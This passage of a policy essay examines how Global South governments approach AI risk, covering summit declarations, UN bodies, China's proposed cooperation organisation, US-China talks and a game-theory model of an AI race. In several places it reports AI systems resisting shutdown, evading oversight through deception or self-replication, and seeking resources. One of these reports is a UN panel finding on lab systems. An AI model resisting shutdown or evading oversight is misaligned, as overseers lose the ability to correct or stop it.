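| Manipulation | Trust in technology is high and schooling is shorter | Not necessarily |
| Subordinated cultures | Models learn mainly from Western texts and Western judgements | No |
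| Mass death from misaligned AI | Greater exposure is not shown | Yes |

For the last risk, Abungu and colleagues repeat the familiar argument that AI could seek resources and resist being switched off. They add that mass deaths in the South from a technology that the North built and mainly profits from would be especially unjust. They also argue that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in the traditions of many communities in the Global South. If they are right about that duty, concern for people who don't yet exist is not unique to Western philosophers.

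Other writers also call for early action but don't mention extinction. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in Rwanda's The New Times, argues that countries should not wait until they are more developed, because AI already affects decisions about their schools, hospitals and finances. *AI and the Global South* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also calls for early regulation but concentrates on labour and industry.

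### Answers to Abungu and colleagues

A critic can reply that five of the six risks are larger versions of what the distraction argument calls present harms. Those five justify attention to powerful AI, but only the sixth justifies attention to extinction. A country's greater exposure doesn't strengthen that case, because if everyone dies, Kenya is no more exposed than Canada. Exposure does matter in disasters short of extinction, such as an engineered epidemic or the failure of a global payment system, because a country with few hospitals or small reserves would lose more people.

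The evidence for some of the vulnerabilities is also thin. Abungu and colleagues argue that people in the South are easier to manipulate, citing surveys of trust in AI and findings that less educated people more often believe false information. Neither measures how people in the South respond to a persuasive AI. High trust may be a fair estimate of how much AI could help someone whose nearest doctor is a day away.

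Others may suspect that the paper's agenda came from the North with its funding, since a Canadian think tank published it and several of its writers hold posts at Western institutions. The same suspicion would apply to Singh and Vale, so it isn't a reason to favor either side.

The most serious objection is that small governments have few resources to spare. Abungu and colleagues admit that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already consume these countries' resources. In 2024 they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. A critic could conclude that such a state should first learn to inspect a welfare algorithm or a police camera network. But their recommendations would take fewer resources than that. They propose forming a group of experts on advanced AI, including advanced AI in national policy, and building coalitions to put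 joint pressure on companies and Western governments.

Concerns about present harms and extinction also overlap, because some present harms make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity. For instance, a state whose citizens no longer believe official announcements will handle an epidemic badly. The two agendas also need many of the same people. An official who can make a foreign company explain why its model fails in Hausa has many of the skills needed to question the company about whether the model can be switched off.

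## What Global South governments ask for: access, capacity and a vote

In international talks on AI since 2023, most Global South governments have asked for computing power, training and a say in writing the rules. Some have also signed warnings about AI escaping human control, mostly at the first two summits, before the hosts moved the agenda to other topics.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In May 2024 ministers from 27 countries and the European Union met in Seoul and went further than the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, the Philippines, Chile and Mexico signed the resulting statement, while China attended but did not sign.

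France renamed the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The Paris statement listed wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides, as its first priority. Its signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the one to the integrity of information. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government complained that the text was too vague about governance and national security. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa signed.

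India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The hosts widened the agenda from frontier risks and guardrails to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability (The Week, 2026). According to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, including democratising AI resources, secure and trusted systems, science and human capital. None is devoted to catastrophic risk. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

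| Summit | Endorsed by | On catastrophic risk | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Russia, Iran, South Africa |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Models that might "evade human oversight" | China, Brazil, Russia |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including the African Union | Nothing explicit | United States, Britain, Russia |
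| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 at first | No pillar about it | Neither the United States nor China |

Sources differ on how many endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Fortune (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations, *Dawn* 86 countries, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, 91 endorsers. Late signatures and the inclusion of organisations probably explain the difference. The declaration is non-binding, like the others.

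AI companies' promises changed more between the Seoul and New Delhi summits than governments' statements did. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and two firms from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". In New Delhi, developers agreed to share data on how people use their models and to build benchmarks for many languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Unlike a promise to stop, usage data and language benchmarks would be useful even if every model were harmless.

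### India and Brazil

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said at the Paris summit, which he co-chaired, that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that "no one holds the key to our collective future" except humans. This reply assumes that humans will stay in control, which is what the extinction argument questions.

Indian officials have been less dismissive in less widely read documents. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the main risks, alongside malicious use, bias and threats to national security, but describe loss of control mainly as a potential disruption to public order and safety. The guidelines favour existing laws, voluntary measures and a new AI Safety Institute over a separate AI law for now.

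Abhishek Singh, who leads the Indian government's AI programme, said at the New Delhi summit that safe and trusted AI is "something that nobody disagrees with". He mentioned the international safety report and argued that, besides identifying the risks of frontier models, countries need tools to measure them. Most existing benchmarks are in English, while India has 22 official languages. India's officials therefore accept much of the Western list of risks but complain that they have not been given the tools to measure them.

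Brazil's main complaint is concentration. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge", and he asked for AI that reflects the cultural diversity of the Global South. His government had just announced a plan to spend 23 billion reais, roughly $4 billion, on AI, including a supercomputer. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI and regulate others by degree of risk. The bill takes Brazil further than India towards binding law, but its bans mostly concern what people do with AI.

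In July 2025 Lula hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in Rio de Janeiro, where they issued a separate statement on AI. They wrote that global governance "should mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", with the United Nations at its centre. They also defended digital sovereignty, which includes each state's right to make its own rules. China, India, Russia and Iran could all agree to this because "potential risks" does not specify a particular danger. Russia could take it to mean that foreigners might switch off its AI systems, and Iran that it might be refused access to AI.

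### African positions

African Union foreign ministers endorsed a *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. It describes its approach as Africa-centric and development-focused, and calls for member states to build skills, data and infrastructure, attract investment, cooperate with each other and minimise risks.

At the United Nations in July 2026, Mohamed Menfi, who heads Libya's Presidential Council, presented what he called a unified African position. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he said that Africa has 1.4 billion people and fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres. Comparing data with minerals, he said Africans had refused to cede their natural resources and would also refuse to let others exploit their data without sharing the benefit. He wanted African countries to help design the rules as well as follow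 them.

Kenya is more involved than any other Global South government in the institutions that deal with frontier AI. It was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, says it is the only member from the Global South, though Singapore is also a member and some would count it as part of the Global South. Thigo wants the word "safety" to cover environmental harm, bias and misinformation. He also argues that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". By that definition, China is in the North, and France and Canada are nearly as dependent as Kenya.

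Rwanda has courted investors and companies. In April 2025 it hosted a summit in Kigali at which African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Paul Kagame launched a commission in July 2026 with about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. South Africa used its 2025 presidency of the G20 to promote an AI initiative for the continent. Rwanda, South Africa and Kenya all want more capacity in Africa, but they look for it in different places, and only Kenya has made testing frontier models part of its diplomacy.

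### Singapore, Georgia and El Salvador

Singapore comes closest to treating advanced AI as a danger in its own right. Whether it counts as part of the Global South is debatable, because it is richer than most of Europe but belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which was on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute in July 2026, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The first edition, in 2025, brought together researchers from China and the United States. Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in January 2026 that advises companies to limit in advance what an agent may do and to keep people accountable for it. Singapore treats loss of control as something scientists need to learn to measure and offers them a place to meet, but it does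 not ask anyone to slow down.

Elsewhere, the vocabulary of extinction sometimes has a different meaning. Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, told the UN meeting in July 2026 that AI was "an autonomous force" that could make decisions independently, and he called for preventing "existential risks" and aligning AI with human values. But he feared AI that distorts people's view of reality and takes away their control of language and culture. He also warned of a "new digital tyranny" that would infringe national sovereignty, a fear very close to Putin's.

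El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, spoke just before Kavelashvili and took nearly the opposite position. "Our challenge is not one of slowing technological progress," he said, describing his country's law to promote AI and its new AI agency. Smaller countries that have just begun to attract technology companies have an obvious reason to dislike a slowdown.

### How safety grows to include access

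Few of these officials reject the word "safety". Instead, they broaden it to include local-language testing, equal access and representation. They reason roughly that developers test AI mostly in English and in rich countries, so people elsewhere face risks that nobody has measured. In their view, only governments with trained staff, data and computing power can measure those risks, and only governments with a seat in the negotiations can insist that developers act on the results.

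Good evidence supports the first step. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", and its translation for a patient described the antibiotics in an intravenous drip as insecticides. Such errors could kill someone, and testing in English would not find them.

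The last step is weaker because "capacity" can mean two things. A government needs skilled evaluators and permission to examine a model to find out whether it is dangerous, but it needs data centres, electricity and a lot of money to build an AI industry. Most requests are for industrial capacity, which doesn't automatically bring the ability to evaluate models. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), for example, asks for financing and capacity-building so that the Global South can use AI for development.

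Wider access can also reduce safety, since each additional user of a very capable model might misuse it. Officials who ask for open models seldom discuss this risk. They could fairly answer that American and Chinese companies already supply such models to anyone who pays, and that withholding them from Kenyans while Californians use them would be hard to defend as a safety measure.

### The network launched in New Delhi

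The most practical result of this wider idea of safety is the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its founders include the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation led by Urvashi Aneja. Aneja pointed out that many poorer countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She argued that independent organisations could do some of the work, because they see how people use AI in clinics, schools and courts, which laboratory tests miss.

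The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, as a basis for reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- new methods of evaluation, tried out on AI's effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools give doctors and other health workers what they need

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained why translated benchmarks are not enough. In some local languages, people say a pregnant woman has "thrown away water" when her waters have broken, and a health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub described a risk unrelated to language. Farming advice in a man's voice could lead to violence in some households, because a husband may object to his wife talking to it. A tester in San Francisco would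 probably not think of either case.

The work is hard to scale. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane works on 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could keep such careful, community-led testing going across thousands of languages. Amir Banifatemi of the consulting firm Cognizant said that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

None of the five projects tests whether a model deceives its evaluators or resists being shut down. This is reasonable for organisations with small budgets, since British and American institutes already run such tests. But governments that rely on the network will learn very little about loss of control, though they will learn a lot about whether AI serves their citizens. The guidelines for buyers may be the most useful project for learning about both, because a health ministry with a large contract can demand test results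 that a small regulator could not obtain.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

Poorer countries have most of the votes in the United Nations General Assembly, which created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence without recommending policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all 193 member states and covers only civilian uses of AI.

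The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned against stifling technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for frameworks that guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries". China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Ukraine abstained because the Russian expert had links to a state-owned bank.

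About half of the panel's members come from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and the poorer parts of Asia, not counting the two from China. But several of them work at Western universities, such as Hoda Heidari, an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, so nationality is only a rough guide to whose experience they bring.

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the gap between AI's fast-growing abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave misuse by private individuals as one example. It also wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratories AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel quantified the complaint about concentration, reporting that the United States has about 75 per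 cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Ressa told governments that the report's contents were "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all 40 members had to be able to accept them.

Governments received the report in Geneva on 6 July at the first session of the Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, and promised proposals for a global fund to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over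 the previous six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Loss of control is not among them, though it did come up in Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that participants also acknowledged the widening gap between capabilities and risk management. Loss of control evidently united governments less than development did.

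Neither body can make law. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the General Assembly has so far scheduled only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China offers developing countries another forum. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and his government issued the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which cites both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. *Toward a Shared Future* (Biegon, 2025), from Kenya's public broadcaster, emphasised the plan's promises of openness, safety and equitable access for the Global South.

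On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twelve of the founders are Asian countries and ten are African, and the rest include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). South Africa and Kenya are among the African founders. Eight more governments (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Khamenei had feared an international AI agency, but his successors' government was willing to join one led by China that has no inspectors.

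Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, analysed the agreement. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI, and any state may apply to join. Its four purposes are to develop AI for everyone's benefit, to expand cooperation, to bridge the AI divide, and to address risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Its council will decide by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present, and China will have no veto. If all 29 founders became members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 of those 20 could pass a decision. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, when two members would make a quorum, and Magliveras worries that the organisation would then amount to a bilateral arrangement. Companies and individuals may contribute money if the council approves, which could matter if members are slow to pay.

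| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Report, without recommendations | Reliable methods of control "are lacking" |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states | Discuss; the co-chairs publish a summary | Not among the four areas of convergence |
| WAICO | 37 signatories by the end of July 2026 | Take decisions by two-thirds, once in force | Not named among its purposes |

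Chinese leaders spoke about control at the conference that followed the signing, but outside the agreement. Xi Jinping said in his speech there, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), that countries should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which is more detailed, the organisers ask leading AI companies to develop frontier models "with prudence" and give them guardrails, and call for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. The chair's statement is not binding, and WAICO's founders could have written these points into the agreement.

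Xi also offered practical help. Over five years China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries, set up AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. Shared evenly among 130 countries, the training places would come to only about eight per country per year. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion, held under rules of anonymity, whose participants thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing free models than through diplomacy. Some called WAICO an exercise in optics.

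### China's claim to speak for the Global South

Xi called the founding of WAICO a move "to answer the call of the Global South". Chinese institutions often present China and the Global South as sharing one position. CGTN's *World AI Conference* quotes a vice president of Fudan University on reports that show "the perspective and stands of China and the Global South".

The claim has some basis. The Group of 77 regularly speaks in the UN as "the Group of 77 and China", and many poorer governments also ask, as China does, to put capacity-building first. When Xi objects to stretching the idea of national security, he is defending China's access to chips, but officials in countries that cannot buy the best American models or chips may well agree with him.

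Membership of WAICO is the best available test, because signing an agreement takes a little more commitment than applauding a speech, and it counts against the claim. Not all 37 signatories belong to the Group of 77, and even if they did, they would make up little more than a quarter of it. Only 13 of Africa's 54 countries had signed by the end of July. The lists of prominent founders from Caixin Global (2026), TNW and China's foreign ministry all omit India, the most populous country in the Global South, which they would probably have included if it had signed.

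Several developing countries have also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. India joined in February 2026, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama followed by the end of June. Kazakhstan signed both Pax Silica and WAICO within a month. Many members of Pax Silica are anxious about the United States too, and after Washington held back Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, they wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American AI. These governments want suppliers and guarantees, so it makes sense for them to talk to more than one supplier.

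An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina that China's claim to be a developing country is increasingly strained as its economic power grows. Kendra Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to bring the Global South onto Chinese technology, but finds the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts of this kind.

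China's views on extreme risks are also an unreliable guide to those of poorer countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) that for many poorer countries, AI uses in health, farming and education are "often more immediate than debates over frontier model governance". That is probably true of most ministries' daily work, but India, Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia signed the Seoul statement on models that evade oversight, which China did not sign.

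### Whether inclusion weakens safety

As the number of signatories to the summit texts rose from under thirty to about ninety, the language about catastrophe faded, and it was gone by the Paris summit. A plausible reason is that a consensus text keeps only what every signatory accepts, and each new signatory brings its own priority. Time spent on language benchmarks in a two-day meeting also leaves less for discussing thresholds for frontier models.

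But other things changed between Seoul and Paris. Donald Trump returned to the White House, and his government opposed talk of safety at summits. The French hosts wanted investment in French AI. The two countries that refused to sign the Paris text, the United States and Britain, are both rich, and Britain refused partly because it considered the text too weak on security. African, Asian and Latin American countries had already signed the Seoul text, the strongest of the four on loss of control.

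The language also faded at a more exclusive meeting, which suggests that including more countries was not the main cause. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Tanner and colleagues, they agreed measures to protect children online, and their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of incident reports. They left the G7's own voluntary reporting scheme for advanced AI out of their final texts.

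Half of the scientific panel's members come from developing countries and it works by consensus, yet it still warned of catastrophic outcomes and of AI that resists shutdown. The summits were about as mixed but did not keep the warning, probably because their officials answer to finance ministries and voters, while the panel's scientists answer for the evidence. In the survey of submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments as a group put capacity ahead of safety, which fits this explanation, though the published result does not separate rich governments from poor ones.

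The summits also lost less than the change in wording suggests, because the earlier declarations imposed no duties on any government. The thresholds that companies promised in Seoul were more substantial, and the New Delhi summit left them in place while adding weaker promises.

Countries without frontier laboratories would give up very little if American and Chinese companies had to accept limits, so they are natural supporters of such limits. The smaller states that pushed for nuclear test bans in the 1950s were in a similar position. Few governments in the Global South have pushed for limits so far, because most hope to obtain the models that a limit would hold back.

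## Which international agreements these positions allow

Even if every government in the Global South asked for limits on frontier AI, those limits would bind nobody unless the United States and China accepted them. Whether an international agreement on AI is feasible depends on four conditions:

1. Every party recognises a danger that the agreement would reduce.
2. No party sees the remedy as aimed at itself.
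3. The parties can check whether the others comply.
4. The states whose absence would defeat the agreement take part.

States can support the same agreement because of different fears. A Chinese official who fears AI outside the Party's control and an American who fears extinction could both want developers to prove that they can shut a model down. Good verification also reduces the need for trust, and a statement of principle needs almost no verification because it requires nothing that a state could secretly fail to do.

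### Which states have to take part

The United States and China matter most for training frontier models because they hold most of the computing power. A few other countries make things that frontier developers can't easily replace. The Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory. Today, Russia, Iran, India and Brazil could all stay out of a limit on training without weakening it much.

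Enforcement will involve more countries later. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so twenty countries may eventually be able to train a model that only two can train now. Developers can also rent computers abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Malaysia and the Gulf states host many data centres, so they matter more for enforcement than one would expect from the models they build. Russia or Iran could one day take in developers whom other governments had banned, much as some countries register ships that others would not certify.

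States can join an agreement in stages. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, and France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992.

### A race between two states

Suppose that two states can each either hold back from building more powerful AI or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets a benefit worth 3. A state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing by either state also brings a probability p that AI escapes control, which costs both of them 100. One state's expected result is then:

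| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 − 100p |
| It races | 5 − 100p | 2 − 100p |

A state that expects the other to hold back will do the same only if 3 is more than 5 − 100p, that is, if p is above 2 per cent. Holding back together is therefore stable only if each state believes the danger is above 2 per cent, whatever the true figure is.

A state that expects the other to race faces the danger whatever it does. Leaving the danger aside, it gets 2 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it races. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, at every value of p. If both states put the danger at 5 per cent, each gets −3 when both race and would get 3 if both held back, but neither can bring about that better outcome alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player must be assured that the other will hold back, as well as persuaded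 of the danger.

Holding back lowers a state's payoff by 2 whatever the other does (3 instead of 5, or 0 instead of 2). It also avoids an expected loss of 100p, but only if the other state holds back too. If q is the probability that the other does so, holding back is the better choice when 100p × q is more than 2. A state that puts the danger at 4 per cent must therefore be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will hold back, while one that puts it at 10 per cent must be more than 20 per cent sure.

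Promises provide little of this assurance. A state that secretly means to race still benefits if the other holds back, so it would promise restraint just as a sincere state would. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A promise is more convincing when breaking it would be visible, or when the state had to give something up to make it.

If one state puts the danger at only 1 per cent, racing alone is worth 4 to it and mutual restraint is worth 3, so it would race even if it fully trusted the other. It would prefer mutual restraint if it received a benefit worth more than 1 for holding back. A state that puts the danger at 5 per cent would gain from providing that benefit. If it gave up 1.5, it would keep 1.5 from mutual restraint, compared with 0 from racing alone. Even with the benefit, the first state would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the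 other was holding back.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and several assumptions affect the result:

- The danger is the same with one racer as with two. If a second racer added more than 2 percentage points, holding back would pay even against a racer, and mutual racing would no longer be stable.
- There are only two racers. If a third went ahead regardless, holding back would cost 2 and save nothing.
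- The prize is modest. If racing alone were worth 20, because the winner expected lasting dominance, each state would have to put the danger above 17 per cent.
- Falling behind is bearable. If it were worth −20 instead of 0, a state that put the danger at 10 per cent would have to be about 73 per cent sure of the other, up from 20.
- Neither state can react in time. If each could see the other start to race and immediately follow, nobody could race alone for long. The choice would be between 3 and 2 − 100p, and even a state that saw no danger at all would prefer to hold back.

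Dario Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger implies that falling behind is intolerable, and Chinese officials who fear permanent exclusion hold a similar view. These fears make an agreement harder to reach even if both governments accept the extinction argument. Good monitoring makes an agreement easier to reach, including when one government doesn't accept that argument.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2024

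American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side protested against American restrictions. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

After Trump met Xi in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, and in Beijing in May 2026 the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue between their governments (Xiao, Sun and colleagues 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University).

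Xi visited Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, Xi proposed discussing AI's risks and benefits, preventing its misuse together and keeping it under human control. He also wanted the two countries to develop their strengths "instead of guarding against each other", probably a complaint about export controls.

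The White House said the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Xinhua has used the new term inconsistently. In its September account, both presidents say *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence). In its Chinese account of the November meeting, Trump wants cooperation on *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence), while Xi still says *rengong zhineng*. Because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, a promise about it could apply to a spam filter, and negotiators will need another word for the systems that the extinction warnings are about.

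The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their governments described the AI part of the meeting differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Both agreed that humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| Control of AI in general | Both agreed that guardrails are good | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
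| Common rules | Trump said they had agreed to write safety rules together | Xi asked for more communication and coordination |

The American version comes from Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) includes the remark about guardrails, and Sputnik's Chinese service carried Trump's statement about common rules. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which attributes the statement about human control to Xi and doesn't record Trump's agreement.

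The accounts don't contradict each other, since a summary can leave things out. But both governments published the 2024 nuclear commitment, while only one has described the military pledge, so there is weaker evidence that both feel bound by it. Bessent's wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version might not cover a drone that chose its own target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

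Trump was less accommodating on civilian AI, warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the September summit, Xi had likewise asked for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. The next opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

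Experts have been talking for longer than officials. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019. The talks cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and military confidence-building, and have produced three reports on terminology. These reports are useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. But the participants cannot make commitments for their governments, and the experts Brookings invites may have little influence on the Trump administration.

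### Two readings of China's signals

The optimistic case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a MIRI memo from July 2026, collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. Besides Xi's speech that month, it quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Beijing's governance initiative of the same year supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN.

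These signals are better than a sceptic might expect, because several come from top leaders. Ding's remark resembles the fourth premise of the extinction argument, that competition discourages caution. The November *Qiushi* essay, published after the memo, would strengthen the case. But MIRI has a cause to promote and gathered only favourable evidence, omitting China's refusal to sign the Seoul statement. The memo also mixes leaders' speeches with the views of individual scientists, who can't speak for the state.

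Sceptics point to how China has handled arms-control talks that conflicted with its other interests. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, which suggests that it treats dialogue as a concession it can withdraw. It has also consistently rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In 2020 Fu Cong, then its senior arms-control diplomat, said that China would happily join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

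Fu's remark suggests that China might see an AI freeze that preserved the American lead as a commitment to stay behind. A ceiling at the same level for both countries would suit China better, because the United States would reach it first and have to wait. American negotiators would dislike such a ceiling for the same reason.

I don't think either reading settles how much China would give up, because Washington has never made an offer that would test this. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination and Trump warned about regulation. China's statements are good evidence that it will talk and that some of its leaders take loss of control seriously, but not that it would stop a training run.

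### Shared principles and nuclear decisions

Governments could most easily agree to declare that AI must remain under human control. Xi uses almost these words, Putin wants to define which steps AI agents may not take on their own, and most Global South governments have signed something similar. In 2019 the G20, which includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil, endorsed common principles for AI. The main obstacle now is the US government's dislike of texts that resemble regulation.

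A principle that every government can sign usually changes very little, because one government could take "control" to mean censorship and another could take it to mean domestic chips. Negotiators could reduce the ambiguity by naming an action, such as "Developers must be able to stop any model they operate." That rule is almost as easy to accept as a vague principle, and a government that signed it would have something specific to require of its companies.

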